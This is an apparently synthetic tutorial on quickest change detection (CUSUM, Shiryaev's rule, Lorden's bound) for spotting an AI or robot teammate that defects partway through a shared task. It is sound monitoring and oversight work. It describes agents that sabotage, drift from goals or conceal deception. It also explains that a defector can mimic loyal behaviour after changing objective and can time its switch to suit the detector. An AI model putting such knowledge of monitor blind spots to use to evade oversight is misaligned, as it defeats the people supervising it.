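# Quickest change detection for agents that defect partway through a task

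## What it means for a teammate to defect partway through a task

Quickest change detection is a branch of statistics about noticing a change in time to act on it. An observer receives observations one at a time from a process that shifts at an unknown moment, and tries to detect the shift soon after it happens while keeping false alarms rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, list uses ranging from intrusion detection in computer networks to detecting the start of an epidemic.

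The process can also be an agent, such as a robot or a language model, that works with others on a shared task. The agent may cooperate for most of the task and then defect, meaning that it switches from the team's objective to one that works against it.

### The problem and a running example

A task lasts $T$ steps. At each step the teammate takes an action $X_t$, and an observer sees it. Up to some point the actions follow one probability distribution, $f_0$, the pre-change behaviour. From then on they follow another, $f_1$, the post-change behaviour. The first step that follows the new pattern is the change point, $\nu$:

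$$X_t \sim f_0 \ \text{ for } t < \nu, \qquad X_t \sim f_1 \ \text{ for } t \ge \nu.$$

If the teammate never defects, $\nu = \infty$. The observer knows $f_0$ and $f_1$ but not $\nu$, and may raise the alarm once. Pollak poses the problem in the same form in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, where the goal is to raise the alarm as soon as possible after $\nu$, subject to a limit on false alarms.

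Suppose a task has 200 steps, and at each step the observer expects one particular action from a cooperative teammate. While cooperating, the teammate takes that action with probability 0.9, and deviates the rest of the time because of slips or reasons the observer cannot see. After defecting, the teammate takes the expected action with probability 0.6, since much of what serves the new objective still looks like ordinary work. The observer records whether each action was expected. Defection raises the rate of unexpected actions from one in ten to four in ten, but a teammate who cooperates throughout still produces about 20 of them.

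The example assumes that steps are independent and that the probabilities stay constant between changes. Real agents are less regular because their actions depend on the situation. Scoring each action against what the observer expects in that situation reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Evidence, alarms and delay

The weight of a single action as evidence is its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the action is under post-change than under pre-change behaviour:

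$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

An unexpected action has probability 0.4 after defection and 0.1 before it, so it scores $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ (with natural logarithms). An expected action scores $\log(0.6/0.9) \approx -0.41$. Because the steps are independent, the scores of successive actions add, and three or four expected actions cancel one unexpected action.

The average score per step after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of post-change relative to pre-change behaviour. In the running example,

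$$D = D(f_1 \| f_0) = 0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \log\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31.$$

Before the change, the average score is negative and equals $-D(f_0 \| f_1)$, here about $-0.23$. The direction of the divergence matters because $D(f_0 \| f_1)$ and $D(f_1 \| f_0)$ generally differ in size. Xie, Zou and colleagues point out in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that detection algorithms exploit the change of sign. The running total tends to fall while the teammate cooperates and to climb after it defects.

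$D$ measures how fast evidence accumulates. Over the first 20 steps after defection, the scores add up to about 6.2 on average, and a total of 6.2 means the record is about 500 times more probable under defection than under cooperation. A subtler defector, who still took the expected action with probability 0.85, would lower $D$ to about 0.012, and gathering the same amount of evidence would take roughly 25 times as long. Johnson, Moriarty and Peskir explain in *Detecting Changes in Real-Time Data* that an observer can distinguish two distributions sooner when they are more distinct.

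The observer uses a stopping rule to decide, from the observations so far, whether to raise the alarm now. Formally, the rule is a random time $\tau$, and whether $\tau = n$ may depend only on the first $n$ actions. An alarm with $\tau < \nu$ is a false alarm. When $\tau \ge \nu$, the difference $\tau - \nu$ is the detection delay. If the teammate defects and the task ends without an alarm, the observer has missed the defection, an error that Johnson and colleagues also call "false serenity".

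The usual measure of how often a rule raises false alarms is the mean time to false alarm, $\gamma = \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau]$, the average number of steps before an alarm when the agent never defects. (Xie and colleagues instead use $\gamma$ for the change point.) A low $\gamma$ means many false alarms, but raising it means taking longer to detect a real defection. Three crude rules for the running example illustrate this tradeoff. Each raises an alarm after a run of unexpected actions. Their delays are calculated assuming that no run is already in progress at the change point and that the task does not end before the alarm.

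| Raise the alarm after | Mean time to false alarm | Mean detection delay | Cooperative 200-step tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unexpected action | 10 steps | 1.5 steps | nearly all |
| 2 in a row | 110 steps | 7.8 steps | 84% |
| 3 in a row | 1,110 steps | 23.4 steps | 16% |

Waiting for three in a row gives a mean time to false alarm more than five times the length of the task, but about one loyal teammate in six still gets accused (last column). This happens because $\gamma$ is an average over alarm times that vary widely, so many come early.

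Better detection rules still trade delay against false alarms, but they have a shorter delay for the same false alarm rate. Xie and colleagues simulate noisy data whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at step 500, a shift too small to see in a plot. CUSUM, a rule that adds up log-likelihood ratios and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, detected the shift 60 steps after it happened with a threshold of 2. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at step 112, almost 400 steps before the shift. In a single run by Veeravalli and Banerjee with the same shift, a different rule took about 500 steps. We can't tell from these two runs which rule is better, because a fair comparison needs averages over many runs, with the same mean time to false alarm for both rules.

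A late alarm may be useless. The detection window, $m$, is the number of steps after the change within which an alarm still helps. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which runs change detectors on conversations with language models, counts an alarm as a detection only if it comes at the change or within 33 turns after it. For a defecting teammate, $m$ depends on how soon the damage becomes irreversible.

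### Four things that look like defection

An alarm means the teammate's actions no longer fit the earlier pattern. It does not identify the cause, and at least four situations other than defection also produce many unexpected actions.

Some teammates are hostile from the first step. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), one member of a team of AI agents received the worst possible ranking in a survival exercise and an instruction to sabotage the group. (The teams lost little, perhaps because deliberation diluted the saboteur's contribution.) In the running example, about 40% of such an agent's actions would be unexpected from the start. The observer can then pool all the data to decide whether the agent was hostile from the start ($\nu = 1$) or never hostile ($\nu = \infty$). Pooling works badly when a teammate defects partway through. If the teammate defects at step 151, unexpected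 actions make up about 40% of the last 50 steps but only 17.5% of the whole task.

*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) tested a detector on robots that spread out to cover an area. The detector averaged how probable each robot's actions were under normal behaviour. The detection rate settled after 10 to 20 steps for most antagonists, but not for a "sneaky" agent, which took longest to begin its antagonistic behaviour. The detector also correctly flagged one aggressive robot at the start, then cleared it after a number of normal actions raised its average.

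Slow drift also has no break, but it does change the record. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of language-model agents over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments a model reads), describes goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. More recent agents resist drift better. In the stock-trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), they kept to their goal even under pressure, but they often drifted when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted. In the running example, the probability of the expected action might fall from 0.9 to 0.6 over the whole task, by 0.0015 a step. A detector built for a sudden jump would probably raise an alarm at some point during this decline, but the timing would depend more on the detector's threshold than on any event in the agent.

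Malfunction is harder to distinguish from defection, because things can also break abruptly. If a teammate's search tool starts to return stale files at step 120, its rate of expected actions may suddenly drop from 0.9 to 0.6, and a record of "expected" and "unexpected" actions would look the same as a defector's. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to signals from running agents, with monitors fitted only on healthy runs. Such a monitor needs no examples of failure, but it also has no model of how different causes look. A more detailed record might help, because a broken agent's errors should scatter or repeat pointlessly, whereas a defector's unexpected actions should tend to serve some other goal.

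The last case is an innocent change of plan. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents* (Ravula, Alkoby and Stone, 2019), two "predators" move on a grid with several stationary "prey", and the team succeeds only if both capture the same one. One predator can change its target partway through. Either target serves the team, but an observer who still expects moves towards the old target will see a sudden burst of unexpected moves until it works out the new target. If the predator had defected instead, no plan that serves the team should explain its moves, provided that the observer has considered all such plans.

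That experiment also shows why an observer needs to know how often an agent normally makes unexpected moves before treating a high rate of them as a sign of defection. Ravula and colleagues first gave the move towards the target a weight of 0.9, as in the running example, and then passed the weights through a softmax, a function that here flattened them. With four other moves available, the final probability of the expected move was about 0.59. A loyal predator therefore made unexpected moves about 40% of the time, roughly as often as the defector in the running example.

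### A change of objective and a change of behaviour

The change point $\nu$ must be defined by the agent's behaviour because the observer sees only actions. The agent's objective can change earlier. Suppose the teammate in the running example adopts a hostile objective at step 120 but keeps taking the expected action with probability 0.9 until step 150, and this probability drops to 0.6 at step 151. The change point is 151. From step 121 to step 150, the actions have the same distribution as a loyal teammate's, so no stopping rule that uses only actions can do better than guessing. The scores over those steps average $-0.23$ a step, so without a floor their sum would tend to fall, indicating stronger evidence of loyalty even though the agent's objective is already hostile.

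A teammate that has defected can keep acting as before without pretending, because two objectives often call for the same actions for a while. For example, a courier who has decided to steal a parcel still has to drive to the depot and collect it. Behaviour can also change while the objective stays the same, as it does after a malfunction or a new plan. An alarm triggered by a change in behaviour is therefore only indirect evidence that the objective has changed, and the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that it has not.

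How visible a change is also depends on which signal the observer records. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two agents on a task in which a "speaker" sees the colour of the goal and a "listener" has to move to it. Halfway through training, at episode 20,000, they changed the task. In some runs the reward moved to the landmark farthest from the old goal, and the team's returns soon diverged from those in unchanged runs. In others the landmarks took new colours, and the average returns barely showed the change.

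A detector that read the raw returns caught the change in only one of three runs under each alteration. Smoothing the returns first cut the mean delay to about 50 to 100 episodes but produced about 300 false alarms before anything had changed. A further filtering step reduced the false alarms to about ten but lengthened the mean delay to around 250 episodes. Three runs per condition is a small sample, and these were honest agents whose task had changed. The difficulty still applies to defection, because a real change of objective can have only a small effect on the quantity the observer measures.

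Some researchers study a model's internal activity instead of its behaviour. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites probes that detect concealed deception and others that predict failure earlier than is possible from behaviour. These methods need access to the model's internals, which an observer of somebody else's agent may not have.

### From factory inspection to agents

The theory began with monitoring production in factories. In the 1920s and 1930s, Walter Shewhart proposed plotting measurements from a production line on a chart and raising an alarm the first time one fell outside set limits. The scheme was easy to run, but it used only the latest measurement, so it could be very slow to detect small changes. In 1954, E. S. Page suggested accumulating past evidence, which led to CUSUM. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, both men wanted schemes that worked well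 and were easy for inspectors to use, and did not set out to prove them optimal.

Andrey Kolmogorov drew the young Albert Shiryaev into work at Moscow's Steklov Institute on what the group called "disorder" in an observed process, as Bulinski, Gushchin and colleagues (2025) recall in *Albert Nikolaevich Shiryaev (on his 90th birthday)*. In *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, Shiryaev (1963) posed the problem more formally, treating the moment of disorder as random and looking for the method with the smallest mean delay at a given probability of false alarm. He proved that the best method tracks the posterior probability that the change has already happened. In the standard version, the change has the same small chance of arriving at every step. For a teammate, this chance is the switching probability, $\rho$.

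A prior of that kind is more natural for a machine part that wears out than for an opponent, who may choose when to change. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, used no prior and judged a rule by its worst case, the longest average delay over all possible change points and all possible records before the change. Lorden, who like Page had quality control in mind, showed that Page's rule is close to the best possible by this standard when false alarms are rare. George Moustakides later proved the rule exactly optimal. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe a milder criterion due to Pollak, which averages over the earlier record and takes the worst case only over the change point.

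Research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with strangers without prior coordination, usually gave each teammate a "type", a fixed rule that turns situations into action probabilities. Ravula and colleagues dropped the assumption that a type lasts for the whole task, and found that beliefs built on the full history lag behind a switch by many steps. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) still described fixed types as typical. For deployed language models, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) links monitoring directly to Page's problem. It adds a point relevant to any agent, which is that the monitor may need to track the distribution of the next output given everything before it. For a teammate, this distribution is the policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. A defection detector looks for a change in the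 policy, but sees only one action at each step.

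## How CUSUM and Shiryaev's rule detect a change

One action is rarely enough to tell whether a teammate has defected, so a detector has to combine the scores of many steps. Choosing how far back to go is difficult. At the extremes, one simple detector uses only the latest action and another uses the whole run.

### Why single actions and whole-run averages fail

The simplest detector compares each action separately with a fixed threshold, as Shewhart's control chart did with measurements from a production line. In the running example, an action has only two possible scores. With a threshold below 1.39, the first unexpected action raises the alarm, and a loyal teammate produces one every 10 steps on average, while with a higher threshold no action ever raises it. The observer could reduce false alarms by ignoring some unexpected actions at random, but raising the mean time to false alarm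 to 2,000 steps would mean ignoring 199 out of 200. Detecting a defection would then take about 500 steps, and the task lasts only 200.

Xie and colleagues report, though, that for a given false alarm rate, no other rule has a higher guaranteed chance of raising the alarm at the very step where the change occurs than the chart does. This helps when one observation can reveal the change, but in the running example, a single unexpected action is only four times as probable after defection as before it.

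Averaging over the whole run has the opposite problem. Suppose the observer raises the alarm once more than 25% of all actions have been unexpected, which is halfway between the loyal rate of 10% and the defector's 40%. A teammate who cooperates for $n$ steps and then defects for $m$ steps produces about $0.1n + 0.4m$ unexpected actions. This exceeds 25% of $n + m$ only when $m$ is greater than $n$, so the delay is about as long as the loyal record. If the teammate defects at step 21, the alarm comes at around step 40. If it defects at step 151, the alarm would come at around step 300, long after the task has ended.

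Lowering the cutoff to 15% cuts the delay to about a fifth of the length of the loyal record, but then a single slip in the first six steps triggers an alarm, and 47% of loyal teammates slip that early. The observer can avoid this by ignoring the average for an initial period, but then it cannot detect a defection until that period ends. The robot detector in *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* also averaged over past actions, which probably helps explain why it was slow to settle on the "sneaky" agent.

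Adding up log-likelihood ratios from the first step doesn't help either. After 150 cooperative steps the total is about $-34$, and 50 steps of defection raise it by only about 16.

### CUSUM

Page's solution was to add up the scores without letting the sum fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)\bigr), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

Here $W_{n-1}$ is the evidence carried over from earlier steps and $\ell(X_n)$ is the score of the latest action. The maximum replaces a negative sum with zero. The observer raises the alarm at the first step where $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$.

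While the teammate cooperates, the scores average $-0.23$, so $W_n$ keeps returning to zero and stays there through any run of expected actions. It is zero after five expected actions in a row and still zero after 150, so the next unexpected action raises it to 1.39 in both cases. Expected actions can lower $W_n$ after it has risen, but they can't offset later unexpected actions in advance.

The reset also has a statistical justification. Suppose the observer compares the hypothesis that the change came at step $k$ with the hypothesis that no change has come. Both give the same probabilities to the actions before step $k$, so those actions cancel out, and what remains is the sum of the scores from $k$ onwards. The observer doesn't know $k$ and therefore uses whichever value gives the largest sum:

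$$W_n = \max_{1 \le k \le n+1} \; \sum_{i=k}^{n} \ell(X_i).$$

The value $k = n+1$ means that the change has not happened yet, so its sum is empty and equals zero. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive Page's recursion from this formula. A new action adds the same score to the sum for every earlier $k$, so the largest of these sums remains the largest and only needs to be compared with the new empty sum. The observer can therefore store one number instead of the whole record. A reset means that no earlier change point explains the actions better than loyalty does, so the search starts again from the next step.

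The running example uses an alarm threshold of $b = 5.45$. Each unexpected action scores about $1.386$ and each expected action about $-0.405$. Starting from $W_n = 0$, three unexpected actions in a row raise $W_n$ to 4.16 and a fourth raises it to 5.55, so the fastest possible alarm takes four actions. Unexpected actions mixed with expected ones can also trigger an alarm, such as 5 unexpected actions among 8, 6 among 13 or 7 among 17. A detector with a fixed window would need a separate setting for each of these patterns.

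The trace below follows a teammate who defects at step 8. The fourth column shows the same scores added up without a floor.

| Step | Action | Score | Sum without a floor | $W_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | expected | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | expected | −0.41 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | unexpected | +1.39 | 0.58 | 1.39 |
| 4 | expected | −0.41 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| 5 | expected | −0.41 | −0.24 | 0.58 |
| 6 | expected | −0.41 | −0.64 | 0.17 |
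| 7 | expected | −0.41 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 8 (defects) | unexpected | +1.39 | 0.34 | 1.39 |
| 9 | expected | −0.41 | −0.07 | 0.98 |
| 10 | unexpected | +1.39 | 1.32 | 2.37 |
| 11 | unexpected | +1.39 | 2.71 | 3.75 |
| 12 | expected | −0.41 | 2.30 | 3.35 |
| 13 | expected | −0.41 | 1.90 | 2.94 |
| 14 | unexpected | +1.39 | 3.28 | 4.33 |
| 15 | unexpected | +1.39 | 4.67 | 5.72 (alarm) |

The slip at step 3 raises $W_n$ to 1.39, and the next four expected actions bring it back down. At step 7 the sum would have been $-0.24$, so the floor keeps it at 0. After the defection, five of the first eight actions are unexpected, and the alarm comes at step 15, a delay of 7 steps. The observer is lucky here, since a defector takes only about three unexpected actions in eight steps on average. A detector with a single-action threshold of 1 would have raised the alarm at step 3, while the teammate was still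 loyal.

The sum without a floor reaches only 4.67 at step 15 because it still includes the −1.05 accumulated over the first seven steps. CUSUM's value, $W_n$, is always the difference between this sum and its lowest value so far, counting the starting value of zero. The step after $W_n$ was last zero is an estimate of when the change happened. Here $W_n$ was last zero at step 7, so the estimate is step 8, which is correct. A slip just before the defection would have made the estimate too early.

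Halme and Koivunen give a general guarantee that the mean time to false alarm is at least $e^b$, which is 233 steps for a threshold of $b = 5.45$. The actual mean is much longer in this example. Adding up the probabilities of the possible action sequences gives about 2,000 steps, and roughly one loyal teammate in ten would trigger an alarm during a 200-step task. An observer who wanted a mean of 2,000 steps and relied on the guarantee would set $b$ to about 7.6 and detect a defection later than necessary. Halme and Koivunen note that in practice people usually find the threshold by simulation.

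If $W_n$ is at zero when the teammate defects, the mean delay with this threshold is about 16 steps. The three-in-a-row rule has a longer delay (23 steps) and a shorter mean time to false alarm (1,110 steps), because CUSUM also uses unexpected actions that are close together but not consecutive.

### Shiryaev's rule

CUSUM makes no assumption about how likely the teammate is to defect. Shiryaev's rule assumes a constant switching probability $\rho$, which gives the change point a geometric distribution:

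$$P(\nu = n) = \rho(1-\rho)^{n-1}, \qquad n = 1, 2, \dots$$

With $\rho = 0.001$, the chance of a defection during a 200-step task is about 18%. Under this prior the teammate is certain to defect eventually, but usually long after the task ends.

Let $p_n$ be the posterior probability that the change has happened by step $n$, given the first $n$ actions. The observer starts with $p_0 = 0$ and updates it in two stages. Before seeing the next action, the observer allows for the possibility that the teammate has just switched:

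$$\tilde p_n = p_{n-1} + (1 - p_{n-1})\,\rho.$$

Bayes' rule then brings in the action itself through its likelihood ratio $L(X_n) = f_1(X_n)/f_0(X_n)$, which is 4 for an unexpected action and 2/3 for an expected one:

$$p_n = \frac{\tilde p_n\, L(X_n)}{\tilde p_n\, L(X_n) + 1 - \tilde p_n}.$$

In the trace, $p_7$ is about 0.33% when $\rho = 0.001$. Allowing for a switch at step 8 raises this to 0.43%, and the unexpected action at that step multiplies the odds by four, giving $p_8 \approx 1.7\%$. The table below continues the calculation and repeats it for a teammate who is ten times as likely to switch.

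| Step | $W_n$ | Posterior, $\rho = 0.001$ | Posterior, $\rho = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.39 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 7 | 0 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 8 | 1.39 | 1.7% | 15% |
| 11 | 3.75 | 18% | 69% |
| 13 | 2.94 | 9% | 51% |
| 14 | 4.33 | 28% | 81% |
| 15 | 5.72 | 61% | 95% |

At step 15, when CUSUM raises its alarm, the record is about 300 times more probable if the teammate defected at step 8 than if it never did. Whether the observer should believe the teammate has defected also depends on how rare defections are. If they are as rare as $\rho = 0.001$ implies, there is a 39% chance that the teammate is still loyal.

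Shiryaev's rule raises the alarm when $p_n$ reaches a threshold. A threshold of $1 - \alpha$ keeps the probability of a false alarm, $P(\tau < \nu)$, from exceeding $\alpha$, because when the alarm sounds, the probability that the change has not happened is $1 - p_n$, which is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10\%$, the observer in the example would raise the alarm at step 15 if $\rho = 0.01$ and keep watching if $\rho = 0.001$. The actual false alarm probability is usually lower than $\alpha$, because $p_n$ tends to jump past the threshold. In simulations by Veeravalli and Banerjee, a threshold of 0.99 led to false alarms in 0.56% of runs, about half the permitted 1%.

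The switching probability $\rho$ limits how low the posterior can fall, just as the reset limits how low CUSUM's statistic can fall. In the running example, even a long run of expected actions cannot push the posterior below about $2\rho$, because each step adds back a small probability that the agent has switched. With $\rho = 0.001$, this limit is 0.2%.

If $\rho$ is too high, the posterior can rise through the passage of time alone. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that, when alarms must be very reliable, the balance between elapsed time and evidence depends on how $|\log(1-\rho)|$ compares with $D$. For the subtle defector of the previous section, $D$ is only about 0.012. With $\rho = 0.01$, the prior adds another 0.010 per step, so nearly half of the growth in the posterior log-odds after the change would come from the passage of time.

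### The Shiryaev–Roberts rule

An observer who has no idea what $\rho$ should be can ask what happens to Shiryaev's rule as changes become very rare. The posterior itself shrinks to zero, but the posterior odds divided by $\rho$ approach a useful limit:

$$R_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \; \prod_{i=k}^{n} L(X_i), \qquad R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\,L(X_n), \quad R_0 = 0.$$

The observer raises the alarm when $R_n$ reaches a threshold $A$. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, trace the rule to independent work by Shiryaev on a continuous process and by S. W. Roberts, in 1966, on a shift in the mean of a series of measurements. Pollak named it the Shiryaev–Roberts rule in 1985.

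CUSUM picks the single change point that best fits the record, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible change point, so it also counts others that fit about equally well. In the trace, the Shiryaev–Roberts sum $R_n$ is 3.3 at step 7, 387 at step 14 and 1,552 at step 15. The best single change point, step 8, contributes only 303 of the 1,552.

The false alarm guarantees also follow from the recursion. While the teammate cooperates, $L(X_n)$ averages 1 (in the running example, $0.9 \times 2/3 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1$), so $R_n$ grows by one per step on average. Its mean value at a false alarm therefore equals the mean number of steps taken to reach it. Since $R_n$ is at least $A$ at that point, the mean time to false alarm is at least $A$. A threshold of 1,000 guarantees a mean of at least 1,000 steps, and in the trace it gives an alarm at step 15, the same step as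 CUSUM.

The guarantee for CUSUM follows from this one. All the terms of the sum $R_n$ are positive and $e^{W_n}$ is the largest of them, so $e^{W_n}$ cannot reach $e^b$ before $R_n$ does. CUSUM with threshold $b$ therefore never raises an alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts with threshold $e^b$, and its mean time to false alarm is at least $e^b$.

### What each rule is optimal for

No rule has the shortest delay for every possible change point. Whether a detector is optimal therefore depends on how we combine the delays for different change points into one number and how we measure false alarms. The classical results below also assume independent observations with known distributions before and after the change.

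Shiryaev's criterion averages over the prior. Among all stopping rules that satisfy $P(\tau < \nu) \le \alpha$, it asks for the one that minimises the average delay

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tau - \nu)^+\bigr],$$

where $(x)^+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Shiryaev's rule is exactly optimal for a geometric prior, provided that the threshold makes the false alarm probability equal to $\alpha$. Polunchenko and colleagues point out that an exact match is rarely possible.

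The proof that a single threshold is enough starts with a penalty of $\lambda$ for a false alarm and 1 for each step of delay. The decision depends on the record only through $p_n$. Stopping now has an expected penalty of $\lambda(1 - p_n)$, which falls as $p_n$ rises. Waiting one more step has an expected penalty of $p_n$, plus that of the best continuation. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that there is a single value of $p_n$ above which stopping has the lower expected penalty, so the best rule is to stop when $p_n$ reaches it.

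The guarantee is only as good as the prior. If the observer assumes $\rho = 0.01$ but the true rate is a tenth of that, the rule is optimal for a teammate that doesn't exist. Lorden's worst-case criterion needs no prior. It minimises

$$\sup_{\nu \ge 1}\; \operatorname{ess\,sup}\; \mathbb{E}_\nu\bigl[(\tau - \nu + 1)^+ \,\big|\, X_1, \dots, X_{\nu-1}\bigr]$$

among rules whose mean time to false alarm is at least $\gamma$. The expectation inside is the average delay after a change at step $\nu$, given the actions that came before it. The essential supremum ("ess sup") takes the longest such delay over all earlier records that could occur, and the outer supremum takes the longest over all change points. Lorden counts an alarm at the change point itself as one step of delay, hence the added 1.

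The whole-run average is slowest to detect a switch after a long, spotless record, and its delay can grow without limit as that record lengthens. CUSUM is slowest after any record that leaves $W_n$ at zero. In the running example, its worst average delay is about 16 steps (17 by Lorden's way of counting), whether the teammate has been loyal for one step or a thousand. A teammate able to choose when to switch could do so when $W_n$ is zero, but could not make the average delay any longer.

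Lorden's result for CUSUM is asymptotic. As $\gamma$ grows, the ratio of CUSUM's worst delay to the smallest achievable worst delay approaches 1, but this doesn't rule out a better rule at any particular $\gamma$. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides (1986) proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal at every $\gamma$ when the threshold is chosen so that the mean time to false alarm equals $\gamma$. Ya'acov Ritov reached the same result by a different argument in 1990.

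Under the same limit on false alarms, Pollak's milder criterion, from 1985, minimises

$$\sup_{\nu \ge 1}\; \mathbb{E}_\nu\bigl[\tau - \nu \,\big|\, \tau \ge \nu\bigr],$$

the average delay, at the worst change point, among runs in which no false alarm came first. Polunchenko and colleagues prefer it for practical work because they consider Lorden's double worst case too pessimistic. For CUSUM the two criteria give the same number, apart from Lorden's added step. The hardest change point is the first step, when $W_n$ starts from zero, and no earlier record can leave it any lower.

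Under Pollak's criterion, the ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts rule's delay stays within a constant number of steps of the best possible delay as $\gamma$ grows. Pollak found a variant for which the difference shrinks to zero. It starts $R_n$ at a random value instead of zero, drawn from the distribution that $R_n$ settles into during a long loyal run without an alarm. The average delay is then the same for every change point, so early changes no longer take longer to detect. Nobody had found an exactly optimal rule for the general problem when Polunchenko and colleagues reviewed it in 2013.

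The ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts rule is exactly optimal in a different setting, where a supervisor investigates each alarm, clears the agent if the alarm was false and restarts the detector from zero. If the real change comes only after a long series of false alarms, no other rule with the same mean time to false alarm has a shorter average delay. This setting fits a deployment that runs for months better than a single 200-step task in which the first accusation ends the collaboration.

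Halme and Koivunen compared the rules on simulated noisy data whose mean shifts from 0 to 0.5, with every threshold set for a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 steps. All the rules were slowest when the change came at the first step, where CUSUM had the shortest delay, as Moustakides's theorem implies. For later changes, Shiryaev–Roberts and Shiryaev's rule were faster than CUSUM and nearly equal to each other. A teammate who defects partway through a task usually produces a later change, so an observer who cares more about typical defections than the worst case has some reason to prefer either of these two rules to CUSUM.

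All three criteria penalize each extra step of delay equally. But each successive step by a defector may do more damage, for instance if it uses each system it compromises to reach others. Halme and Koivunen describe a result by Vincent Poor for delay penalties that grow exponentially, by a factor $\beta > 1$ per step. The optimal rule is then CUSUM with $\log \beta$ added to every score. With $\beta = 1.1$, an expected action in the running example would subtract 0.31 instead of 0.41, and an unexpected one would add 1.48 instead of 1.39. The running total then falls more slowly and rises faster, so the observer needs a higher threshold to keep the same mean time to false alarm.

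## How much delay is unavoidable

CUSUM takes about 16 steps on average to detect the defector in the running example, and by Moustakides's theorem, no rule with the same mean time to false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay. The theory can also be used to calculate how much longer an observer has to wait to make false alarms rarer.

### Lorden's law

Let $n^*(\gamma)$ be the shortest worst-case average delay that any stopping rule can achieve when its mean time to false alarm is at least $\gamma$. Lorden showed that

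$$n^*(\gamma) \sim \frac{\log \gamma}{D} \qquad \text{as } \gamma \to \infty,$$

where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

Intuitively, an observer who tolerates only one false alarm in $\gamma$ steps should wait until the record is about $\gamma$ times more probable under defection than under loyalty. This means waiting for the log-likelihood ratio, which grows by $D$ per step after a defection, to reach about $\log\gamma$.

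For $\gamma = 1{,}000$ in the running example, the law gives a delay of $6.91/0.311 \approx 22$ steps. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 7.4 steps, whether $\gamma$ goes from 1,000 to 10,000 or from one million to ten million. Each extra step of delay the observer accepts therefore cuts the false alarm rate by a factor of $e^D \approx 1.37$. Halving $D$ lengthens the delay far more than a tenfold increase in $\gamma$ does, because it doubles the delay.

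Xie and colleagues cite a proof by T. L. Lai that the same lower bound holds under Pollak's milder criterion.

### Why no rule can do better

Lai's argument, which Veeravalli and Banerjee sketch, compares the probability of the same records under loyalty and under defection, a technique called a change of measure.

1. Take any rule with a mean time to false alarm of at least $\gamma$, and divide a loyal run into blocks of $m$ steps. If the chance of a false alarm were above $m/\gamma$ in every block, the first one would come sooner than $\gamma$ steps on average. There must therefore be a block in which, given no earlier alarm, the chance is at most $m/\gamma$. Let the defection begin at the start of that block.
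2. Over the $m$ steps after the defection, the log-likelihood ratio grows to about $mD$. When $m$ is large, it is very unlikely to go above $c = (1+\delta)\,mD$ at any point in the block, where $\delta$ is a small margin such as 0.1.
3. A record with a log-likelihood ratio of at most $c$ is at most $e^c$ times as probable under defection as under loyalty. Adding up all such records that trigger an alarm within the block gives a total probability, under defection, of at most $e^c \, m/\gamma$.
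4. Now choose $m = (1-\delta)\log\gamma / D$. Then $c = (1-\delta^2)\log\gamma$, and the bound in step 3 becomes $m\,\gamma^{-\delta^2}$. As $\gamma$ grows, this goes to zero, because $m$ grows only as fast as $\log\gamma$.

An alarm within the block requires either unusually strong evidence, which is improbable by step 2, or a record of a kind that is improbable by steps 3 and 4. The delay is therefore almost always at least $m$ steps. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, no rule can have a delay much shorter than $\log\gamma/D$ when $\gamma$ is very large.

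The limit does not depend on how the detection rule works. A person reading the logs or a language model acting as a monitor faces the same limit as CUSUM if given only the same actions.

The argument needs $\gamma$ to be very large. With $\gamma = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, $m$ is about 20 and $\gamma^{-\delta^2}$ is about 0.93, so step 4 gives an upper bound of 19 on a probability, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

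### Why the actual delay is shorter

Two finer formulas for CUSUM are more useful at moderate $\gamma$. With a threshold of $b$,

$$\gamma \approx \frac{e^{b} - b - 1}{D(f_0\|f_1)}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{b + e^{-b} - 1}{D}.$$

Both formulas follow from treating CUSUM's statistic $W_n$ as if it moved in tiny steps and landed exactly on the threshold. While the teammate is loyal, $e^{W_n}$ stays level on average, because the likelihood ratio averages 1, and $W_n$ falls by an average of $D(f_0\|f_1)$ per step, so $e^{W_n} - W_n$ rises by that amount. Resets at zero don't affect this, because the curve $e^{W} - W$ is flat at $W = 0$. The difference starts at 1 and equals $e^b - b$ at the alarm, so dividing the total rise by the average rise per step gives the formula for $\gamma$. After a defection, the same reasoning applies to $W_n + e^{-W_n}$, which rises by an average of $D$ per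 step.

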